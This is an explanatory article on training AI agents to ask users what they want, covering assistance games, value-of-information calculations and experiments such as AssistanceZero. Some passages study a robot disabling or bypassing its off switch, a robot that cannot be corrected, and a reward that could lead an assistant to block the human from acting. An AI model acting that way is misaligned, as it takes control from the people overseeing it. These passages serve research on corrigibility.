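# Can AI agents be trained to ask what their users want?

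## What is in dispute when people ask whether goal elicitation can be learned?

Goal elicitation is finding out what a user wants by interacting with them, through questions, proposals or check-ins. AI agents are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks with tools such as search, email or a database. Goal elicitation matters for agents because people often give them underspecified requests, which leave out information that the right result depends on. For example, someone in a company's finance department might ask an agent for "the quarterly report" without saying whether quarters are calendar or fiscal. The agent can pick an interpretation and start work, look for a clue in the company's files, or ask.

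How much the missing detail matters varies from company to company. If the fiscal year starts in July, both readings cover the same three months and only the label on the cover changes. If it starts in February, then in mid-November the latest complete calendar quarter runs from July to September, the latest fiscal quarter runs from August to October, and most of the figures will differ. A sensible colleague would ask only at the company whose fiscal year starts in February.

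Researchers and companies disagree about how to get AI agents to ask users what they want. Some want rules and procedures outside the model to determine when it asks. Others want to train the model to make that decision, by rewarding it for how the whole interaction turns out.

### Three skills

"Learning to ask" covers at least three skills, and an agent can have one without the others.

One is deciding whether to ask at all. Under-asking is failing to ask when the answer is worth the interruption, and over-asking is asking when it isn't. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its account of trustworthy agents that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops to ask may misread the user. Part of the skill is telling which questions the agent can answer itself and which only the user can settle.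 For example, the agent might be able to settle the calendar-or-fiscal question by checking last quarter's report in a shared folder.

Another skill is choosing which question to ask. A clarifying question is meant to recover missing information about the user's goal, and most requests could prompt any number of them. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a user who requests an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the image is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. An agent can be right to interrupt the finance department but still ask about something unimportant, such as the colour of the charts. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) treats deciding when to ask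 and working out how to ask as coupled skills that each need their own training signal.

The question also involves timing, because some gaps come to light only once the work is under way. A check-in is a stop in the middle of a long task to ask, report or get a decision from the user. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tasks built around gaps that emerge during the work. In one, a database question calls for a count of "quick pit stops", but nothing in the material defines how short a quick stop is. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap or what other rules might apply, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

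An agent preparing the quarterly report might discover, two hours in, that a newly acquired subsidiary closes its books in a different month from the parent company. It could stop and ask, or finish everything that doesn't depend on the subsidiary and ask at the end. It could not have asked about this at the start, because it did not yet know that the subsidiary was a problem. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) is entirely about the timing of clarification in long tasks.

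### What training changes

A language model takes in text and produces more text, piece by piece. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights and the settings for sampling the output together give the agent a policy, which maps what the agent has seen to what it does next. For a policy $\pi$, $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after the history $h$. If $h$ is just the request for the quarterly report, the agent might ask about quarters with probability 0.05 and pull the calendar figures straight away with probability 0.95.

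Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by having the model attempt a task many times and scoring each attempt. A complete attempt, from the request to the final result, is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward. Suppose the user wants fiscal quarters and the model produces eight rollouts. In one, it asks, learns that the answer is "fiscal", and delivers the right report for a reward of 1. In the other seven, it guesses calendar quarters and gets 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actions in the successful rollout more likely. Over thousands of different tasks, the model should come to ask questions more often in situations where asking tends to increase the reward.

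Training an agent to ask what its user wants works only if the reward covers the whole interaction (a multi-turn reward). A question doesn't give the user a report, so scoring only the first reply could easily favour a confident guess.

Training of this kind also needs someone to answer the agent's questions thousands of times, so researchers use a user simulator, a program that plays the user. In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) define the simulator as a function that maps the conversation so far to a probability distribution over the user's possible next messages. In practice, they instruct a second language model to act as a person with a particular goal and imitate the style of that person's earlier messages.

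The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts, limits and approval steps. The terminology is unsettled, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out. *SIA* (2026) uses both "harness" and "scaffold" for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. Anthropic lists tools separately and reserves "harness" for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. For goal elicitation, the important distinction is that developers can read and edit the harness line by line but can't do this with the model's weights, which take more training to change.

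### Where the decision to ask can sit

The decision to ask can be encoded in the model's trained weights. The model then asks whenever its policy favours asking over acting, and nothing outside the model determines when it should. Anthropic trains Claude for this directly, by constructing ambiguous scenarios and reinforcing pausing over assuming.

The decision to ask can come from a calculation that runs each time someone uses the model. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure, called REVOIR. A language model proposes several guesses at what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. The procedure then simulates the user's answers to candidate questions, estimates how much better the agent would do after hearing them, and subtracts the burden on the user of reading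 and answering. The agent asks only if the estimated value of asking exceeds that of acting now ($V^{\text{ask}} > V^{\text{act}}$). The calculation also allows for users who correct a result after seeing it. If the finance department will glance at a draft and reply "fiscal, please", and a new version takes a minute, producing the draft may be the easiest way to ask. The method in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it demands of the user, without training the policy.

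A fixed rule of the product can also determine the decision. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a documentation page for a product that writes long reports from web sources, describes how this works in ChatGPT. When a user submits a query, an intermediate model helps clarify what the user wants, then rewrites the query in more detail before the research model starts work. When developers call the research model directly, it starts researching without asking for missing context. An approval step, such as a rule that the agent may never submit expenses without the user's confirmation, is also a fixed rule.

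Both the calculation and the fixed rule are external protocols, meaning procedures outside the model's weights that wholly or partly determine when or what the agent asks. Real products combine such protocols with trained behavior. In ChatGPT's research feature, the product fixes when clarification happens, but a trained model writes the questions. By contrast, as Trinh and colleagues point out, the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, includes a tool for asking the user questions, and the model must judge when to call it.

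### The case for deciding outside the weights

Sun (2026) of IBM Research, in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, is the clearest advocate of separating the decision to ask from the rest of the model's work. In many current systems, a single model call interprets the request, judges whether it contains enough information, picks an action and writes the output. If the agent reports on the wrong quarter, nobody can tell which step failed. In Sun's design, one component estimates the probability that the available information is sufficient, an explicit rule turns that estimate into an action, and another component carries it out. The rule might be "clarify below this threshold, execute above it". It always selects the same action for the same estimate, so a developer can trace a premature report to a bad estimate, a bad threshold or bad execution, and repair only that part. The developer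 can also add hard constraints to the rule, such as requiring a question after a failed attempt instead of a blind retry.

*Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by thirty researchers, also argues that a language model's output probabilities describe which text comes next, not how sure the system should be about the task. The model can give one next word almost all the probability when the system has no good grounds for choosing between calendar and fiscal quarters. It can also spread probability across five phrasings of an answer whose meaning is not in doubt. The paper therefore proposes a separate controller that holds explicit probabilities over the few unknowns that matter, updates them as evidence arrives, and acts to maximise expected benefit net of cost. The paper calls this "Bayesian" control. It applies to the layer that directs the models, and the models'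 own parameters need not be Bayesian.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raise a third consideration, the burden that questions place on users. An interruption that is trivial for one user can infuriate another. They argue that methods that train a policy to ask typically assume this burden is fixed, and that general-purpose reasoning by a language model has no standard for when a question is warranted. They take their own standard from assistance games, which model a person and a machine that share a goal only the person knows. This standard lets the user specify how burdensome questions are.

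The strongest version of this position combines all three, though no single author defends the whole of it. On this view, the decision to ask matters too much to be made where nobody can inspect it, and depends too much on the particular user and stakes to be settled once during training. People who hold this view also tend to dislike rigid rules. Papamarkou and colleagues think fixed, handcrafted workflows cope badly with long and complicated tasks. They concede that ordinary prompting works well when tasks are short and mistakes are easy to correct, and they limit their claim to today's systems built around language models.

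### The case for training the judgment

Trinh and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, observe that leading programming agents already have ways to consult the user but rarely use them at the right moment. In their view, agents lack a kind of judgment they call selective escalation, which means recognising in the middle of a task that neither exploration nor inference will supply missing information, and that someone else has to. They hold that this judgment can be trained, and that a model learns a general sensitivity to uncertainty it cannot resolve rather than a list of cues for each domain.

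Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute models' passivity to standard training methods, which mostly reward a model for its immediate reply and so give it little incentive to seek clarification. They change the reward by simulating how the conversation continues after a reply and scoring the reply on that basis, so a question can earn credit for the better result it leads to.

Pranav M R and colleagues explain why choosing which question to ask is a natural thing to learn. The best question is about whichever omission would do the most avoidable damage, but the assistant rarely knows in advance which omission that is, so it has to predict. Training is good at this kind of prediction from experience, which is hard to write down as a rule. For example, "Always confirm the reporting period" helps with a request for a quarterly report but not with a request for a picture of breakfast.

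The most general version comes from *Interaction Models*, by the AI company Thinking Machines. It invokes the "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, to suggest that advances in general capabilities will outpace hand-crafted systems for managing interaction. It argues that interactivity has to be part of the model if it is to improve as models grow. It also objects that the components of a harness are much less intelligent than the model they govern. *Interaction Models* is about live speech and video, where these components detect when a speaker has finished, so the argument applies to clarifying questions only by extension. The extension is easy to make, though, because a threshold applied without reading a company's accounts is a poor way to judge whether fiscal quarters matter to them.

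This position is also a composite. In its strongest form, it holds that deciding whether to ask, what to ask and when to check in is part of doing a task well, that these decisions draw on the same understanding of the task as the work itself, and that a reward for the whole interaction can teach them together. Anthropic trains its models to pause but still sees a need for outside rules. It lets users require approval for particular actions and treats both the model and the harness as points of oversight.

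The two camps disagree less than their labels suggest, because a decision rule can be learned without being inside the model's weights. Sun allows the rule in the outer layer to be learned. For example, a company could train a small separate program to judge whether a request needs a question, and that program would be both learned and an external protocol. So evidence that asking can be learned would count against anyone who thinks the rule must be written by hand, but it wouldn't affect Sun's main argument, which is about inspection and repair. Evidence that moving the decision out of the model discards information the decision needs would weaken that argument.

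### "End-to-end" comes in degrees

End-to-end training means training the whole behaviour from its outcomes, with no separately designed rule for asking. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses the term for its own method, which trains a model in both when to ask and what to ask. But the method also includes special markers that separate clarifying questions from private reasoning, and rewards designed specifically for the timing and content of questions. So even a policy that is learned throughout can depend on many human design decisions.

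The training set-up of Pranav M R and colleagues shows how many. They begin with a very detailed description of an image. A language model, following their prompt, breaks it into separate details and attaches to each detail $i$ an importance weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the model's weights) and a yes-or-no check. The procedure hides a set $H$ of these details, and another model writes a natural-sounding request from the rest. A simulated user sees the full description, under instructions to answer only what the assistant asks and never to volunteer anything. The assistant itself runs on a single set of weights under three different prompts: one for asking, one for deciding whether to ask again, one for composing the final description $y$. A judge model then applies the checks to $y$. If $R$ is the set of hidden details that pass, the reward is the importance of those details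 as a share of everything hidden:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} w_i}{\sum_{j \in H} w_j}$$

In the quarterly report example, the hidden details might be the type of quarter, with importance 0.9, and the currency, with importance 0.3. An assistant that recovers only the type of quarter scores $0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75$. If every detail counts equally, which is how Pranav M R and colleagues report their scores, it scores 0.5. The policy learns from whichever score the designers choose. They also defined what counts as a detail, set how much the simulated user reveals, and made deciding and asking separate steps.

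How much to penalize an agent for taking up the user's attention is another such choice. Trinh and colleagues base their training reward on a score that combines the share of an agent's questions that were relevant with the share of the planted gaps that it resolved, so irrelevant questions lower the score. Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, at a rate $\lambda$ that they set by hand, and add a judge model's score for qualities such as engagement. REVOIR also needs a penalty for questions, but the user can still change it, whereas a policy trained under a particular $\lambda$ has the effects of that penalty built into its weights, and nobody can look up the value there.

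## Why would a machine that is unsure of its goal ask?

An agent whose score depends on a goal only the user knows can have a reason to ask about it, even if nobody rewards the questions themselves. Researchers developed this theory for robots and other automated assistants before today's language models existed.

### A game with a hidden goal

An assistance game has two players, a human and a machine, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that only the human knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game by a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, a set of possible goals $\Theta$, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that depends on the state $s$, the human's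 action $a^H$, the machine's action $a^R$ and the goal $\theta$.

The game starts with a goal, $\theta$, drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees $\theta$. On every turn, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. In the quarterly report example, $\theta$ is "calendar" or "fiscal", and both players do well only if the report matches $\theta$.

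The machine's objective is always to get the human what the human wants, and only its estimate of what that is changes. It could infer from watching someone in the morning that they want coffee, but it shouldn't end up wanting coffee itself. Watching is a poor way to learn, because someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows where the spare supplies are. The person might do better to explain, and the machine might do better to ask what the button with the steam symbol is for. Because the human and the machine share the same reward, teaching and asking can both raise it, even though neither is rewarded directly.

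*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already studied assistants that help a person whose goal is hidden. It treats the person as part of the environment, with habits the assistant has to predict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the person as a player, who may accept a worse result on one turn to teach the machine something.

### Asking as an ordinary action

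Suppose the machine has a fixed model of how the human behaves, $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. The game then becomes a problem for a single decision-maker, known as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In such a problem the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the decision-maker can't see the whole state. Here the goal is the part it can't see, and the human's behaviour provides evidence about it. The machine keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible goal, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the human does something:

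$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

For example, the finance agent might start with a probability of 0.6 for calendar quarters and 0.4 for fiscal. It asks, and under its model of users, they answer this question correctly 95% of the time. If the reply is "fiscal", the probability of fiscal rises to $0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03)$, or about 0.93.

Asking a question is an action like any other. It uses up a turn, may annoy the user, and adds nothing to the report, but it changes the agent's belief about what the user wants, and every later action depends on that belief. The best policy needs no separate rule for asking, because it asks whenever the expected improvement in later actions is worth more than the turn. This is the theory behind REVOIR.

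A machine can ask about a person's goal without using words. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a machine that unlocks doors in a maze for a person whose destination it doesn't know. The machine can choose which doors to open so that the person's route reveals the destination.

A machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to ask only if it can learn more about that goal from the answer. In an ordinary decision problem, an agent that is unsure of the reward can replace the possible rewards with their average and behave in exactly the same way. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that this works only if the agent can't learn any more about the reward. If someone's responses depend on the true goal, an agent that simply averages misses the chance to learn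 from them.

### The off-switch calculation

*The Off-Switch Game* reduces the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for a human. It can act immediately without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off, so waiting is a very simple way to check in with the user.

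Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

A human who always judges correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The difference of 4 is the harm that the human is expected to prevent.

Now let the human err at rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad. They wrongly stop some good actions and wrongly allow some bad ones, and deferring is worth

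$$0.6 \times 10(1 - e) + 0.4 \times (-10)e = 6 - 10e.$$

Deferring beats acting only when $e$ is below 0.4. If the human is wrong one time in ten, deferring is still worth 5. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1, so the robot would do better to act.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal, and the robot gives a probability $p$ of at least one half to the action being good, deferring is better than acting exactly when $e < 1 - p$, meaning the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted alone.

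Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring to the human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This is because the human allows the action only if it is good, and otherwise stops the robot before it does harm.

In their model, a fallible human errs mostly on actions where a mistake does little damage, rather than at a constant rate. The human allows an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is here the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. With $\beta = 5$, the human misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time, and an action worth +1 or −1 about 45% of the time.

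### How certainty removes the reason to ask

The gain from deferring to a perfect judge in this example is $10(1 - p)$. It falls from 4 when $p$ is 0.6 to 0.1 when $p$ is 0.99, and to zero when the robot is certain. If the robot is certain, deferring to even a slightly fallible human is a net loss. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to let the toddler switch it off.

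However, $p$ is the robot's own estimate, which can be wrong. Suppose the true probability is still 0.6 but the robot puts it at 0.99, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts, although the true values are 2 for acting and 5.5 for deferring. The calculation treats justified and unjustified confidence the same way. An agent that is sure "quarterly" means calendar quarters will never ask about it, even if it asks sensibly about everything it is unsure of.

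*The Off-Switch Game* models one decision, but *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same link to uncertainty in a variant. There, an imperfectly rational human communicates a preference, and the robot estimates the human's values from it. The robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those values.

An agent with no idea what the user wants can't pick a sensible action to propose, so making it as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers and can set how uncertain it is. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty made it defer more and help less, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the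 result as a fine balance. The faster drop is a difficulty for general-purpose agents, which usually have many actions to choose from.

In the original game, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. Similarly, the finance agent might open last quarter's report instead of interrupting anyone. That is harmless, but the same reasoning is more worrying when it leads an agent to bypass an off switch.

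### What the theory assumes

The case for asking depends on the machine having a correct prior, meaning the right starting probabilities for the possible goals. If the machine gives a goal zero probability at first, Bayes' rule can never raise it, whatever the user says. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also assumes that both players know the prior, and concedes that this is unlikely in real applications.

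The machine also needs an accurate model of the human. If users approve drafts out of politeness and the machine treats approval as a careful judgement, it will become confident about the goal without good evidence. The goal must also stay fixed. It is represented by $\theta$, which is drawn at random before the first turn, so the setup leaves out users who work out what they want as they go.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a bad prior and a crude model of the human can together produce a machine that nobody can correct. In its example, a person and a robot are building a small structure. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The person will add one more block, and then the robot will add another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

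The robot assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone. Someone building A would then always choose the side, while someone building B could start with either block and would choose the side half the time. If the robot starts with probability $b$ for A and sees a block go at the side, its new probability for A is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$ this comes to one third, so the robot still guesses B and puts its own block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot concludes that they want B and puts its block at the side, so it builds B either way. This happens whenever $b$ starts below one third, and assuming the person is more rational doesn't prevent it.

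A better model of the person does help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that people choose a block partly for what it will tell the robot. Someone who wants B would do best to place a block on top, which leaves no doubt, so the robot can take a block at the side to mean A. In the limit of perfectly rational players, the robot becomes certain of the right shape after one move, from any starting belief that doesn't rule it out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives optimal play in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

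Many requests don't meet those conditions, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the games in which one action fits several goals. Their demonstration is a calculation on the block example, not a trial with people. Earlier critics of this kind of robot objected that it depends on people intending to send signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do than a robot that takes every action literally does. A well-chosen question comes close to creating the missing conditions. For example, "Calendar or fiscal?" gives each goal its own reply, and the user can answer in one word.

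### Does training find the policy that asks?

All of this describes the best policy, which reinforcement learning may not find. Training works in small steps from noisy scores and can settle on a much worse policy. Computing the best policy directly is generally impractical too. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing optimal actions in their hidden-goal problems is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, so no efficient general method is known.

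In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly. They measure how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies chosen in hindsight. The guarantees apply only to algorithms designed for that setting and don't carry over to the usual ways of training a language model.

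*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experimental test so far. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks, a person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. Both can move around and place or break blocks. Each correct change earns the pair 1 point and each incorrect one loses them 1. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The players can't talk, so the assistant has to learn the plan by watching what the person builds and which of the assistant's blocks they remove.

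Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. With a simulated human as partner, the assistant contributed 0% of the house. The reward was too noisy because it depended partly on what the human did, and even a sensible guess about an unseen plan often lost a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to be a mistake, so the policy learned to do almost nothing.

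The best PPO variant, which used extra training signals and rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, reached about 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward no longer matches the assistance game and could teach an assistant to stop the human from acting so that it can collect the points itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. One neural network predicts the hidden plan, the human's next action and the value of the current position. It also proposes actions. A search uses the predictions to look ahead, and training moves the network's proposals towards the actions the search rates highest. The assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158.

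When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, the assistant did just as well, so training had moved the benefit of explicit planning into the weights. This supports the view that a policy can learn this kind of judgement, but PPO's failure suggests that a shared reward alone may not be enough to teach it. The designers also had to give the network a separate prediction task and a planner to learn from.

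How well the assistants did also depended on the model of the human they trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, and the assistants that trained with near-optimal simulated builders did worst. The best assistants trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 building sessions.

They then compared their assistant with two trained the way language models usually are. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next, and the other was trained further to imitate an expert human assistant. With the simulated human they chose for this comparison, those two built 2% and 3% of the house, while the assistant trained through the game built 26%. The comparison slightly favors AssistanceZero because the imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help. It also leaves out full reinforcement learning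 from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its responses. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method is hard to apply when a single action, such as a step to the left, means little by itself.

Sixteen people also tried the assistants. Each built a house once for practice, then built the same house four more times in varying order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it handled corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones itself.

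This is good evidence that training can produce an assistant that acts well when it is unsure of a person's goal. It isn't evidence about clarifying questions, because the assistant had no way to ask one. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to extend the method to language models. Chat messages would be the actions and written task descriptions would be the hidden goals, while a user simulator would supply the replies and a judge model the reward. Pranav M R and colleagues use a similar training set-up. Laidlaw and colleagues haven't trained a language model this way, but they expect that one would ask clarifying questions, especially when a task is too complicated to describe in a message or two.

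## Can the worth of a question be calculated before it is asked?

An agent in an assistance game should ask a question whenever it expects the answer to improve its later actions enough to outweigh the burden of asking. It has to estimate this improvement before it hears the answer. It can do so by calculating the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the result from knowing an answer before acting. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is a standard source for this method.

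### The calculation

Take the agent's belief $b(\theta)$ as before, and let $U(\theta, a)$ be how good action $a$ is if the user's goal is $\theta$. An agent that acts now should pick the action with the highest average, which is worth

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a).$$

If it first asks a question $q$, it might hear any of several answers $y$. Each answer would give it a new belief $b_y$, and it would pick the best action for that belief. The value of the question is the average over the possible answers, minus the value of acting now:

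$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b).$$

If the question costs the user $c$ in time and attention, the agent should ask when $\text{VoI}(q) > c$.

In the quarterly report example, suppose the agent gives calendar quarters a probability of 0.7 and fiscal quarters 0.3. The right report is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the agent acts now, it produces the calendar report, which is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ on average. If it asks and the user answers correctly, it produces the right report, worth 10. So the question is worth up to 3.

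Now suppose a wrong report has a value of −20, perhaps because someone will send it to the bank. Acting now is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$, while acting after a perfect answer is still worth 10, so the question is worth 9. The agent should therefore accept three times as much burden on the user as before. A rule such as "ask when confidence is below 60%" would miss this change, because the agent's confidence is 70% in both cases.

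The answer also has to be reliable enough to act on. In the earlier case where a wrong report is worth 0, the question is worth 3 if users always answer correctly, 2.5 if they answer correctly 95% of the time, and nothing if they answer correctly only 70% of the time. At 70%, the reply "fiscal" would leave the two reports equally likely to be right, so the agent would have no reason to switch from the calendar report and asking couldn't improve the result.

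Cheap corrections can make it better to act first. Suppose the user can reject a wrong report and get the right one at a total cost of 2. Acting first is then worth

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (10 - 2) = 9.4.$$

Asking first is worth 9, because the question always lowers the value of the right report by 1. Correcting a wrong report lowers the value by 2, but this happens in only three cases out of ten, for an average loss of 0.6, so the agent should go ahead without asking. This depends on the user noticing the mistake. If they miss half of the wrong reports, acting first is worth only 8.2, and asking is better again.

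If the agent's beliefs are right, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it was already going to do. Asking is then a mistake only when the burden on the user outweighs the value of the answer.

### A question about font colour

The information gain of a question is how much its answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty, whether or not the answer affects the result. Researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy, $H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log_2 b(\theta)$, which is zero when the agent is certain and one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. Information gain is then the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

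Suppose the agent is 70% sure about the quarters but has no idea whether the user wants the headings in black or dark blue. A perfect answer about the quarters removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty and one about the heading colour removes 1 bit, so an agent that maximises information gain would ask about the colour first. But if the right colour adds 0.1 to the value of the report, a guess adds 0.05 on average and a perfect answer adds 0.1. The colour question is therefore worth 0.05, while the question about quarters is worth 3.

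Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal when asking a question carries no penalty and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the user's true intent. Information gain is therefore the right measure for an agent whose only task is to infer what the user wants. An agent that has to produce a report must also account for which uncertainties affect the report.

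Some methods get closer to calculating a question's worth by measuring uncertainty about the answer to a request. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several language models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy across the groups. It then simulates a user's reply to each candidate question, has the models answer again, and keeps the question that reduces the entropy most, to train a single model to clarify. A question about font colour should score poorly, because the colour wouldn't change the meaning of the models' answers. But the measure ignores stakes. Two models that disagree about calendar and fiscal quarters add the same entropy whether a wrong report costs 20 or nothing.

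### From email to language models

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Microsoft Research, 1999) applied the same kind of reasoning to office software. His test system, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier that he first trained on about 1,000 messages. It then calculated expected utility to choose between waiting, asking, and opening the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

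If the only options are to act or wait, the calculation reduces to a threshold. Let $G$ mean that the user wants the help and $A$ that the system provides it. Acting is better when the probability of $G$ is above

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)}{[u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)] + [u(A, G) - u(\neg A, G)]}.$$

The threshold is the harm done by unwanted help divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of wanted help. If the harm is 1 and the benefit is 0.6, the threshold is $1/1.6$, or about 0.63, and the system should help only when the probability that the user wants help is higher than that. If the system can also ask, with a penalty of 0.2, and get a correct answer, it should wait when the probability is below one third, ask when it is between one third and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

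Horvitz's twelve design principles include asking the user about key uncertainties, while taking into account the disruption caused by needless questions. He also advises designers to limit the harm from poor guesses, and to have software do less, but do it correctly, in uncertain cases. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week. Even its wrong guesses put users in roughly the right part of the calendar. Both features make a question less valuable, because less is lost by going ahead without an answer.

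In 2018, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III trained a neural network to rank clarifying questions by the expected value of perfect information, so the estimate of a question's worth can itself be learned.

Dong and colleagues applied the full rule to language-model agents in January 2026. A model estimates the probability of each possible goal, proposes questions with a fixed set of answers, and predicts how a user with each goal would reply. It then updates the probabilities for each predicted reply. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and acts once no question's value exceeds that penalty.

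They tested the rule on four tasks. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In the medical version, it had to pick one of 15 diagnoses, for a reward of 10. In the third task, the agent saw a user's choices from five earlier rounds of flights and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The fourth was an online shopping test from which Dong and colleagues had removed details such as size and colour.

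Two games show how the rule responds to stakes when each question carries a penalty of 0.05. In the medical game, the model was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, after nine questions. An agent that stops at 90% confidence would have stopped there. But with a reward of 10 at stake, the calculated value of another question was 0.70, so the agent using the rule continued and reached the right diagnosis, constipation, after thirteen questions. In the animal game, that agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca with only 55% confidence, while the agent with the 90% threshold asked seventeen.

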